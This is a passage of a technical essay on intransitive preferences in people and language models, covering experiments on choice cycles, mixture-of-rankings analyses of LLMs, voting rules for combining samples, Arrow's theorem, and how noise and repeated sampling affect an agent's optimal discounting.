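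Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair. He treated each person's majority choice as their preference and reported that some people's preferences were cyclic. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data with a corrected statistical test and found that only one of the violations of transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues complain that few of the hundreds of later papers citing Tversky mention this.

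Their deeper objection was that even a well-established majority cycle could come from a person whose ranking changes but is always transitive, like the dissertation adviser who picks the nearest meeting place. They therefore tested the triangle inequality, which any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it, but only one did so by more than chance could explain.

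Their own experiment gave 18 unscreened students three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two significantly broke the inequality, both from the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect two or three by chance alone.

The experiment also showed that counting cycles in single passes is misleading. Each student went through all the pairs in a set 20 times, which gave 200 groups of three choices that could each form a cycle. One student had 49 cycles in one set, about as many as coin tosses would produce, yet those choices satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly. The student who significantly violated it had fewer cycles, 29 in one set and 46 in the other.

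These results are good evidence against strong cycles, but not against moderate ones like the cycle that selective integration produces, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

### What choice percentages can hide

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that percentages for separate pairs can't establish whether a person's preferences are transitive. He compares hypothetical people who each go through the same three choices 100 times:

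| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| What each pass looks like | A, B, C on 33 passes; C, A, B on 33; B, C, A on 34 | A over B, B over C and C over A on 66 passes; the reverse cycle on 34 |
| A over B | 66% | 66% |
| B over C | 67% | 66% |
| C over A | 67% | 66% |

The first person gives a transitive ranking on every pass and the second never does, but their percentages are almost identical, and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality. Majority voting would produce the same cycle for both people. Researchers can tell them apart only by keeping the answers from each pass together.

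Birnbaum also objects that the statistical tests wrongly assume people's repeated choices are independent. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, he compared every pair of passes by the same student. For 15 of the 18 students, passes further apart in time were less alike, which suggests that their preferences drifted. Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, answered in *Reply* (2013) that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that their results do not replicate within the same participant. The objection matters less for language models, because separate samples from a fixed prompt are independent.

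Birnbaum prefers a "true and error" model. It assumes that a person's true preferences, which may be cyclic, stay fixed during one pass, and that the person makes independent random errors. Researchers estimate the error rate by asking each question twice in a pass. If the person errs with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so someone who reverses 18% of their answers has an error rate of 10%. Researchers can then use the model to estimate how many people have each pattern of true preferences.

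Despite these objections, Birnbaum agreed in 2011 that there was little evidence of the cycles Tversky had described. In an earlier study of similar gambles, he and Gutierrez had estimated that only about 1% of people truly had cyclic preferences.

Nine years later, his model gave a different result for other gambles. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, examined 100 people's choices among 11 groups of three gambles built like nontransitive dice. In one group, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

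- X paid 15, 15 or 3.
- Y paid 10 whatever happened.
- Z paid 27, 5 or 5.

On both of two passes, 26 people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Nobody chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X both times, as people would if they picked whichever gamble was more likely to pay more. Birnbaum estimated that 51% of people truly preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. The estimates for similar cycles in two other groups of gambles were 34% and 38%, and the average over all 11 groups was 18%.

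The 51% estimate is less reliable than it looks because the model fitted that group of gambles poorly. But the 26 repeated cycles don't depend on the model and are hard to attribute to chance. Butler, one of the original experimenters, replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2023) that the reanalysis generally supported their evidence for cycles and that they had not committed to a direction.

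### Using response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) tries to separate cyclic preferences from noise by using the time people take to choose. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and they make more errors when they like the options about equally. So if someone rarely chooses B over A, slow choices of B are probably errors, while fast ones may reflect a strong preference that the person has only some of the time.

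Their test counts choices up to every possible deadline. It concludes that a person prefers A to B if, whatever the deadline, the person had chosen A at least as often as B by then. To see why this works, let v be the strength of preference on one occasion, positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\int_0^\infty \left[P(v>c)-P(v<-c)\right]dc$$

A choice made before a given deadline means the preference was stronger than some level c. If A is ahead at every deadline, then for every c, preferences stronger than c favour A at least as often as B. The expression in brackets is then never negative, so the average strength can't favour B.

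The test can distinguish a real cycle from a mixture of rankings. In the holiday example, A scores 5 points higher than B on both weather and expense, but 10 points lower on culture. A person who considers one attribute at a time would choose A two times out of three, but should be fastest when choosing B. At short deadlines they would choose B more often than A, so the test would not show that they prefer A.

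Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with lotteries. They looked at every loop of three or more options that could form a cycle. These are averages across participants:

| | 60 people, 960 choices each | 30 people, 200 choices each |
|---|---|---|
| Loops that broke weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Loops in which the test identified every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
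| Share of those loops that were cycles | 19.2% | 13.8% |

One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 65% of the time, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 90% of the time. But they also chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 60% of the time. The test confirmed all three preferences. A second participant had a similar cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the test could not confirm the last one.

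Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, argued that the index of intransitivity originally used in the second experiment had no basis in a quantitative model of choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't use that index, so this criticism doesn't apply to their results.

They call their evidence conclusive, but it depends on response times reflecting strength of preference in the same way whichever option a person chooses. Suppose the person comparing holidays took equally long to decide whichever attribute they considered. A would then be ahead of B at every deadline, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The test would therefore indicate a real cycle, even though every choice followed a transitive ranking. Many experiments support the link between strength and speed, so the results still favour real cycles in some people. But both experiments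 used lotteries chosen to study intransitivity, so cycles may be much rarer in ordinary choices.

### Seven language models

Chawla and colleagues carried out a similar investigation with seven open-weight language models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. They gave the models four tasks, each with 50 items:

- choosing the funnier of two jokes
- choosing which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using dilemmas from an earlier experiment called the Moral Machine
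- choosing the US city with the larger population
- choosing the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings, and answered each version repeatedly. The researchers labelled the options with random letters so that a bias towards the letter A, for example, wouldn't systematically favour one item. The models had to choose one option, and the researchers discarded answers that named neither.

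The first test was whether a single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices. Such a ranking implies strong stochastic transitivity. This means if a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. For example, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

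Real data will sometimes break this rule by chance. The researchers therefore scored each item by its average success against all the others, and estimated how the chance of winning rose with the difference between two scores. They used these estimates to simulate the experiment 1,000 times, then compared the size of the violations in the simulated and real data.

The real violations were significantly larger in nearly all cases. They remained so when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain the result. But some differences were tiny. The average excess violation was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations. With so many comparisons, even a small departure from a single ranking can be statistically significant.

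Chawla and colleagues say that no "random utility" model can explain the choices, using the term for models that add independent noise from one distribution to a fixed score for each option. Other researchers use it more broadly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that if the noise can be correlated between options, a random utility model can represent any mixture of transitive rankings. In that broader sense, the model that Regenwetter and colleagues defend for people and the explanation that Chawla and colleagues propose are both random utility models.

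### How many rankings?

Their explanation is that a language model switches between several rankings. For each comparison, it picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then either tosses a coin, with probability αₖ, or chooses according to the scores θ in that ranking:

$$P_{AB}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\frac{e^{\theta_{Ak}}}{e^{\theta_{Ak}}+e^{\theta_{Bk}}}\right]$$

The analysis allowed up to five rankings and summarised their probabilities as an effective number. This is 1 if a single ranking governs every choice and 2 if two are equally common. If one ranking governs 90% of choices and another 10%, the effective number is about 1.4. The estimates were:

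| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

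An asterisk marks an estimate that the fitting procedure did not reliably converge on. Values close to five are also uncertain, because the method was less accurate on simulated data with five rankings than on data with fewer.

Some of the rankings have a plausible interpretation. In the human answers to the car dilemmas, the most common ranking, with 59% of the weight, prioritized children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, prioritized doctors and executives. Gemma 4 had only one ranking, which resembled the more common human one. On factual questions, the rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings put it third, while its most common one put it 41st out of 50.

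To check whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues withheld all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, so the high estimates there, such as 4.86 for OLMo 3, are less reliable.

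A mixture of rankings also can't explain all the violations. OLMo 3's effective number of rankings on half-lives was 1.00, yet its excess violation was 7.7 percentage points, one of the largest in the study. Gemma 3 had a single ranking on three tasks but failed the single-ranking test on all three. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a mixture of rankings from noise that is correlated between items. A model may also compare certain pairs without following any ranking, as in selective integration.

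### Do the models' majority choices form cycles?

A model can break strong stochastic transitivity without having a majority cycle. Suppose it picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with independent noise, it would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Yet a majority vote on each pair would still rank A first, then B, then C.

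A model can also have several rankings without producing a majority cycle. If it follows one ranking without error on 60% of runs and another on 40%, the effective number of rankings is 1.96, but the majority follows the first ranking in every vote.

Chawla and colleagues give one example of what appears to be a real majority cycle. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

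The study doesn't report how many such cycles there were. According to its appendix, the researchers also measured violations of weak stochastic transitivity, which would indicate majority cycles, but the table gives only the strong version and a related measure. The average size of the violations doesn't reveal the number either, because an average of nine points could come from near-certain cycles in about one in eleven groups of three items, or from smaller shortfalls across most groups with no majority cycles.

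The reported violation rates are little help in judging how common majority cycles are. For DeepSeek-R1 on city populations, the main text gives an average rate of 5.7% and the appendix gives 42%, without explaining the difference. Both figures count violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without a majority cycle. The study therefore shows that a single ranking with independent noise often describes these models poorly, and that majority cycles can occur, but not that they are common.

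### A single scale of value

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found more support for single rankings. According to Graham and colleagues, they gave language models thousands of choices between two options and fitted a Thurstonian model, which assigns each option an average value with normally distributed noise around it. The fit improved steadily as the language models got larger.

Like the Bradley–Terry model, a Thurstonian model can't have a majority cycle. If it fits a language model's choices closely, most of those choices must be consistent with one ranking. But a small share of the options could still form cycles even when the overall fit is good. Chawla and colleagues applied a much stricter standard by looking for any significant departure from a single ranking.

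The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Gemma 4, the newer and larger of the two Gemma models, had a single ranking on three of the four tasks, which is compatible with improvement at larger sizes. But the smaller Gemma 3 also had a single ranking on three tasks, though not the same three. In addition, the seven models came from several families and had different training, so they are a poor test of the effect of size.

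A choice between two options can also make a model seem to have a preference when it has none. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving people from different countries. Graham and colleagues report that when Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The earlier choices might have reflected weak cues, such as associations with a country's name, rather than a view about whose life was worth more.

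Regenwetter and colleagues make the same criticism of experiments on people, where forced choices between options that someone likes equally can produce a majority cycle by accident. Chawla and colleagues partly allow for this by including coin tosses in their mixture. But if an indifferent model consistently follows some irrelevant cue, its choices could look like a ranking in the analysis. A neutral option would have helped to distinguish indifference from a ranking, especially for the jokes and the car dilemmas.

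Researchers have since also questioned what the fitted values mean. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that picks A over B also picks an improved version of A over B. For example, a model that prefers one job to another should still prefer it if its salary goes up. Graham and colleagues report that models at every level of capability often failed this test. If a model that fails also prefers the improved job to the original, its preferences form a cycle: it prefers the improved job to the original, the original to the other job, and the other job to the improved one. This is a majority cycle only if each preference holds in most of the model's answers when it is asked repeatedly.

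Graham and colleagues cite two further studies from 2026, one finding that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing, and the other that its stated preferences don't predict its behaviour on real tasks. Even if the preferences fitted to a model's questionnaire answers contain no cycles, that is therefore weak evidence that the model would choose without cycles while working as an agent.

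### Cycles in models used as judges

Cycles cause a practical problem when a language model judges other models' answers. Many evaluations save time by comparing each model with one fixed baseline instead of with every other model. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that these judges' preferences were not transitive and that the resulting rankings depended on the choice of baseline.

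Suppose a judge prefers A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. If C is the baseline, B ranks above A because B beats C and A loses to C, even though the judge prefers A when it compares A and B directly. If B is the baseline, A ranks above C because A beats B and C loses to B, even though the judge prefers C to A.

Asking the judge several times about each pair would help only if the cycle came from random errors. If the judge's majority choices form a cycle, the final ranking will depend on the baseline no matter how many times the judge votes.

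## Which ways of combining samples avoid cycles?

A majority cycle can arise when an agent holds a separate vote on each pair of options. Other rules avoid cycles by turning the same samples into a single ranking or choice, but each has a drawback.

Suppose the agent choosing a holiday takes nine samples. Four judge by weather and rank the options A, B, C. Two judge by culture and rank them B, C, A. Three judge by expense and rank them C, A, B. The pairwise votes form a cycle:

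- A beats B by 7 to 2.
- B beats C by 6 to 3.
- C beats A by 5 to 4.

### Points and closest rankings

The Borda count awards points by rank. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. A gets 11 points, and B and C get 8 each. Because each option has a single total, the options can always be ranked by total without a cycle, though some may tie.

An option's points equal the number of pairwise votes it receives (A gets seven against B and four against C), so Borda reflects the size of each majority. But it can fail to choose an option that beats all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters in which one candidate wins all three of its pairwise votes but gets 38 points, while a rival gets 44.

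The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the samples, counting one each time a sample orders a pair of options the opposite way. The ranking A, B, C has 10 disagreements because two samples put B above A, three put C above B, and five put C above A. The next best ranking, C, A, B, has 12. Kemeny therefore follows the two larger majorities and goes against the narrowest. Unlike Borda, it always ranks an option first if that option beats every other option in pairwise majority votes.

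Kemeny is hard to compute for long lists. Three options have six possible rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Shortcuts exist, but no known method is fast for every long list. A faster substitute is to choose the sampled ranking with the fewest disagreements with the rest. In this example, that ranking is also A, B, C. The chosen ranking never has more than twice as many disagreements as the best possible ranking.

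Neither rule helps if the agent applies it afresh to each pair. With only two options, both rules reduce to a majority vote, so the agent's choices form the same cycle. To avoid the cycle, the agent has to rank the whole list once and answer later questions from that ranking.

### Voting on the whole menu

The agent could instead choose from all the options in each sample and take the most frequent choice, as self-consistency does with answers. A wins with four votes, against three for C and two for B. But if B sells out, its two votes go to C, which then beats A by five to four. This method avoids the cycle, but whether the agent chooses A or C now depends on whether B is available.

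Borda and Kemeny have the same problem, and so does any rule that follows the majority when there are two options. Whichever of the three holidays the rule picks, most samples prefer one of the others to it. If the remaining holiday is removed, the rule has to switch to the one most samples prefer.

Counting favourites can also go wrong when there is no cycle. *Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three samples rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A has the most first places but loses to each of the others by 4 to 3. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, reduces this risk. In the holiday case it eliminates B and picks C, so two reasonable voting methods give different results on the same menu.

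### Averaging scores

If each sample gives the options scores, the agent can average them. The averages always form an order, and removing B doesn't affect how A compares with C, as long as the samples score each option on its own merits. But the result depends on how the samples use the scale. In this example, the samples score the holidays from 0 to 10:

| Samples | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
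| Four judging by weather | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Two judging by culture | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Three judging by expense | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 5.9 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

C comes first because the samples that rank it last still give it a fairly high score. If the four weather samples instead used the full scale and gave 10, 5 and 0, the averages would become 6.8, 5.3 and 4.6. A would then come first and C last, although no sample had changed its ranking. Averaging therefore makes sense only if a score of 8 means much the same in every sample.

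The median score is less sensitive to stretched scales. With the first set of scores, B and C tie for first with a median of 7. With the second, C is first with 7, and A and B both have 5.

### Following one sample or keeping to past choices

An agent could also draw one sample and follow its ranking throughout. Its choices would then always be transitive, but this removes no noise. If the agent's runs follow the three rankings in the proportions above, two restarts would draw the same ranking only 36% of the time.

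A further possibility is to record each choice and refuse any later one that would complete a cycle. If the agent first chooses A over B, and then B over C, it must keep A above C even though C would win that vote. This protects it from paying to go round in a circle, but the result depends on the order of the questions:

| Pairs voted on | Choice the record forces | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
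| A or B, then B or C | A over C, against a 5–4 majority | A, B, C |
| B or C, then C or A | B over A, against a 7–2 majority | B, C, A |
| C or A, then A or B | C over B, against a 6–3 majority | C, A, B |

Anyone who controls the order of the questions can therefore make any holiday win, even B, which ranks first in only two samples. The agent can prevent this by holding all the votes first, then recording the majorities from largest to smallest, a method called ranked pairs. In this example, it gives the same ranking as Kemeny.

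When there is a cycle, an agent can also choose by lottery. Ma and colleagues use a lottery that no single option or other lottery beats on average. For the nine samples, it picks C with probability 5/9, A with 3/9 and B with 1/9. Such a lottery always exists, and if one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. Liu and colleagues prove that if no option does and there are no ties, the lottery mixes at least three options. This is an awkward solution for an agent trying to remove noise, because it makes the final choice random.

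### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some cost is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a method of combining rankings:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for any combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always an order, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
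- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the result ranks two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

With more than two options, no method can meet all five. Each of the methods above drops at least one, or uses information that Arrow excluded:

| Method | First choice here | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|
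| Majority vote on each pair | None | Social ordering |
| Borda | A | Independence |
| Kemeny | A | Independence |
| Most first places | A | Independence, weak Pareto |
| Average scores | Depends on the scores | None, but it needs more than rankings |
| One chosen sample | That sample's favourite | Non-dictatorship |
| Keeping to past choices | Depends on the order of questions | Independence, weak Pareto |
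| Lottery | Varies | Social ordering |

One change to the nine samples shows the failures of independence. Suppose B moves to last place in every sample, while the order of A and C stays the same. Borda then ranks C ahead of A by 14 points to 13. Kemeny and the count of first places also switch to C. So does an agent that keeps to past choices and votes on A and B, then B and C, then C and A.

Counting first places can violate weak Pareto. If all nine samples ranked the holidays A, B, C, then B and C would tie with no first places, although every sample prefers B to C. Keeping to past choices can also violate it when there are at least four options. If three samples rank the options A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B, then majorities choose D over A, A over B, and B over C. An agent that records those choices first must then choose D over C to avoid a cycle, although all three samples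 prefer C.

Pairwise voting also avoids cycles if the possible rankings are restricted in the right way. Suppose the options are refunds of 0, 50 and 100 dollars, and each sample has a preferred amount and likes the others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority votes on such "single-peaked" preferences always form an order. In this example, no sample ranks the 50 dollar refund last. The nine holiday samples are not single-peaked on any scale, because each holiday comes last in at least two of them.

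### Does the theorem apply to one agent?

Arrow's theorem is mathematical, so it applies to samples as well as citizens, but some of its conditions matter less for samples. Arrow described these conditions as value judgments about the sovereignty and rationality of citizens. Non-dictatorship loses its moral force for samples, because ignoring eight out of nine isn't unfair to them as it would be to citizens. There is still a statistical reason to use every sample, since ignoring some wastes computation and information.

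One of the main defences of independence is that methods that violate it are open to strategic voting, such as ranking a favourite's closest rival last to deny it Borda points. Borda reportedly answered that his method was for honest people. The strategic voting argument doesn't apply when an agent doesn't know its samples will be put to a vote, because it has no reason to misreport its ranking. But the person who writes the menu may have a reason to manipulate the result. A travel agent who wants to sell A instead of C can do it by adding B.

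The most promising way around Arrow's theorem is to use scores, because samples from one model may share a scale. Median grading meets versions of all five of the theorem's conditions adapted to grades, at least with an odd number of voters. According to the encyclopedia, this depends on voters meaning the same thing by each grade, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies if their thresholds for grades can differ widely. The economist Amartya Sen similarly found that numerical measures of preference don't help unless they can be compared between people.

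Samples from one prompt share the same trained weights and instructions, so they have more in common than most voters do. They may still use different scales, because a run that scores options by weather may use the numbers differently from one that scores them by expense. The prompt can narrow the difference by defining what particular scores mean.

It also matters whether the samples are noisy measurements of one ranking. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, treats each vote as a noisy perception of a correct outcome and shows that only some common voting rules are the best estimate under any model of independent noise. Kemeny is one that is. In Condorcet's noise model, which *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes, a sample gets each pair right with probability p and starts again if its answers form a cycle.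 For m options, the probability of a ranking with d disagreements with the truth is then proportional to

$$p^{\,m(m-1)/2-d}\,(1-p)^{d}$$

If p is above one half, each extra disagreement makes the data less likely, so the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be the true one. With p = 0.7 and all six rankings equally likely beforehand, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 76% given the nine samples.

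That figure would be misleading for the holiday agent, whose samples use different criteria. In Condorcet's model, taking more samples would remove the cycle. If the cycle persists however many samples the agent takes, the model is wrong and there is no single ranking for Kemeny's method to estimate. The method would still give a consistent order by overruling the narrowest majority, but that choice would be a convention.

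### Tests on language models

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had models list several possible answers in order of likelihood, then combined eight such lists per question. Besides Borda and instant-runoff voting, they tried a reciprocal rule that gives one point for first place, a half for second and a third for third. These are average accuracies on six sets of questions, in percent:

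| Model | Plain vote | Borda | Instant-runoff | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The strongest model gained less than half a point. The larger gains may come partly from the prompt, since listing alternatives could itself improve a model's reasoning. The researchers checked this by taking the top answer from a single list and found no consistent benefit. But they checked only two sets of questions, and about 70% of Llama's average gain with Borda came from a third set, on unscrambling words.

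Each sample usually contains one answer rather than a ranking. Hua and colleagues therefore take each pair of answers, compare how confident the model was in the samples that gave them, and use the results to adjust the vote count. Across 33 combinations of model and test, this raised accuracy by an average of about two points compared with ordinary and weighted votes. The confidence comparisons can form a cycle, as nontransitive dice do, but the method combines them into one score per answer before choosing.

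Both studies used questions with correct answers, so they provide evidence about accuracy but not about whether these rules give a model stable preferences. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no correct answer. It repeatedly splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and selects the rule whose two rankings agree most on average. The paper applies the test to peer review, contests and elections, but an agent could split its samples the same way. The test measures only consistency, so it could favour a rule that reliably repeats a bias shared by the samples.

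## Does cheap voting remove the case for inconsistent choice?

The psychological case for inconsistent choice depends on late noise that the brain can't remove. An agent that can rerun itself with little compute can average most of this noise away. In the selective integration model, such an agent does best by giving every attribute its full weight, so it has no reason to choose in cycles. But if the agent already gives less weight to the attributes on which an option loses, voting makes its cycles more reliable.

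### What averaging does to the best discount

In that model, each option has a running total, w is the discount on whichever option is worse on the current attribute, and ξ is the late noise per step. Suppose an agent compares the same two options E times, with fresh late noise each time, and averages the final totals. The evidence is the same in every run, so averaging leaves it unchanged, but the late noise shrinks:

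$$\xi_{\text{average}}=\frac{\xi}{\sqrt{E}}$$

Take the earlier example of a better option averaging 100 and a worse one averaging 95, with a standard deviation of 10, twelve steps and late noise of 15 per step. The model's equations give roughly these results:

| Runs averaged | Best w | Accuracy at w = 0 | Accuracy at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 75% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 84% | 85% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 87% | 86% |
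| 100 | 0.01 or less | 89% | 86% |

With a single run, any w from 0.4 to 1 gives accuracy within half a point of the best. As the agent adds runs, the best w falls roughly in proportion to 1/E. Equal weighting becomes more accurate than a w of 0.5 at about seven runs. A discount that raises accuracy by nine points with one run lowers it by two or three points with a hundred.

Tsetsos and colleagues simulated only single decisions, so the figures for repeated runs were calculated from their equations and are not experimental results. The closest direct test is Hägele and colleagues' ensembling experiment, which used science questions with known answers rather than choices between options with several attributes.

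Most agents don't keep running totals to average, so they would have to vote on the final choices. With equal weighting, voting converges on the same choice as averaging. When the options are close, it needs π/2 (about 1.6) times as many runs as averaging, because each vote records which option was ahead but not by how much.

### Errors that every run shares

Even with unlimited runs, equal weighting is right only 89% of the time in this example, because the values still vary. The standard deviation of 10 could come from unreliable information or from the agent misreading good information. If the agent misreads the values differently on every run, averaging 16 runs gives the right choice 99.7% of the time. If the information is unreliable, every run uses the same wrong values, and averaging 16 runs gives the right choice 87% of the time. More information would help in that case. With 48 attributes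 instead of twelve and no late noise, equal weighting would be right 99% of the time.

A language model processes the same prompt in nearly the same way each time, and most of the randomness enters later, when it samples tokens. Most of its noise is therefore late, but a wrong number that the model writes down and then uses to compare two options acts as early noise. Voting can reduce both kinds because both vary between runs, but it can't correct a wrong price in the prompt, which is the same in every run.

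Averaging noisy runs also differs from switching the noise off. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) trained small neural networks with random noise added to each neuron's input. The networks often performed best with about as much noise as they had in training, and removing it made them worse. A neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged shows why. If its input is zero apart from noise with a standard deviation of 1, its average output is about 0.4. Without noise, its output is zero. Training adjusts the rest of the network to the average of 0.4, so switching off the noise creates a consistent error.

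Averaging the outputs of many noisy runs should avoid this error, because each run still has the noise the network was trained with. Eckstein and Srinivasan didn't test that, and networks with noise added after the neuron's response did best with no noise. But if training has adapted an agent to its sampling noise, voting over samples may be safer than setting the temperature to zero.

### Voting when the agent already discounts

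Voting removes noise but leaves w as it was. Suppose an agent makes independent choices at the rates from the first experiment by Tsetsos and colleagues, which were 61%, 63% and 62% for the three steps of the cycle. With one choice per pair, the chance of a cycle in either direction is

$$0.61\times0.63\times0.62+0.39\times0.37\times0.38\approx0.29$$

Coin tosses would give 25%, so the agent's single choices would look almost random. Voting changes that:

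| Votes per pair | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 11 | 51% |
| 101 | 98% |

These rates are averages over 28 people, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't describe any one person. Some people had stronger cycles, including one participant in the fourth experiment who made the three choices in the same cycle 70%, 69% and 69% of the time. An agent with those rates would produce a cycle 36% of the time with one choice per pair, and over 99.9% of the time with 101 votes per pair.

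A cycle among equally good options does little harm unless someone exploits it. But the discount can also lead the agent to a worse option, and voting makes that mistake more likely. In the holiday example, A scored 20, 15 and 10 for weather, expense and culture, a total of 45. Suppose B now scores 16, 11 and 21, a total of 48. With w at 0.5, A gets full credit for weather and expense but half for culture, and ends with 40 points. B gets full credit only for culture and ends with 34.5. With late noise of 10 per step, one run picks A 59% of the time, and B wins the other 41% because of the noise. A majority vote of 101 runs picks A about 97% of the time.

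The agent therefore needs to remove the discount before it votes. One way is to score each holiday in a separate prompt, without showing the agent the alternatives, so that it doesn't know which option is worse on an attribute and can't discount it. Tsetsos and colleagues measured w only in people, and we don't yet know whether language models discount losing attributes in the same way.

### When votes are scarce

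Each run costs money, which limits the number of runs, so voting will usually leave some late noise and a small discount may still improve accuracy. With four runs, a w of 0.2 gives about 86% accuracy, compared with 84% for equal weighting. Limited computation creates a milder form of the trade-off that the brain faces.

The price of a run determines how mild it is. Suppose the loss from noise is a/E after E runs, and each run costs c. The agent wants to minimise

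$$\frac{a}{E}+cE$$

which it does by choosing E = √(a/c). The remaining loss from noise is then √(ac). If runs become 100 times cheaper, the agent should buy ten times as many, and the remaining loss falls to a tenth. The best w falls by about the same factor. It doesn't reach zero while runs cost anything, but it soon becomes too small to matter.

A digital agent also has better remedies than discounting. In the example, eight runs with equal weighting are as accurate as four runs with the best discount, and they don't produce cycles. The agent can also save its extra runs for close or important choices.

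Amplifying both inputs equally is another remedy. Tsetsos and colleagues ruled it out for brains because it would use too much energy, and they add that discounting saves energy by reducing neural firing. Neither point applies well to software. Multiplying a number by four takes a computer no more energy than multiplying it by one, and an agent has to process both values before it can discount one of them. However, amplification helps only if the late noise stays the same size, and in a language model that noise might grow with the inputs.

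### If precision gets cheaper

Other researchers have explained different kinds of irrational choice as a response to limited precision. In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues studied gambles that pay a prize x with probability p. In their model, a person values the gamble at v(x) × w(p), where w is now a function that can distort the probability, and late noise affects the choice. They searched for the v and w that would earn the person the most money. Without noise, the best functions left x and p undistorted, but with noise they compressed both, making differences between small values count for more than equal differences between large ones. For example, taking square roots turns prizes of 4 and 9 into 2 and 3, but prizes of 81 and 86 into 9 and 9.3. Compression puts some gambles in the wrong order,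 but it moves many close ones further apart, so noise is less likely to reverse the choice.

Selective integration and the gambling model both predict that the useful distortion disappears as noise does. They differ on what voting does to an agent that keeps its distortion. In the gambling model, each gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is, so the majority choices can't form a cycle, but they can still be consistently wrong. Suppose an agent takes the square root of prizes and leaves probabilities alone. It values a certain $3,000 at 54.8 and an 80% chance of $4,000 at 50.6. With enough votes it will always take the certain $3,000, although the gamble pays $3,200 on average.

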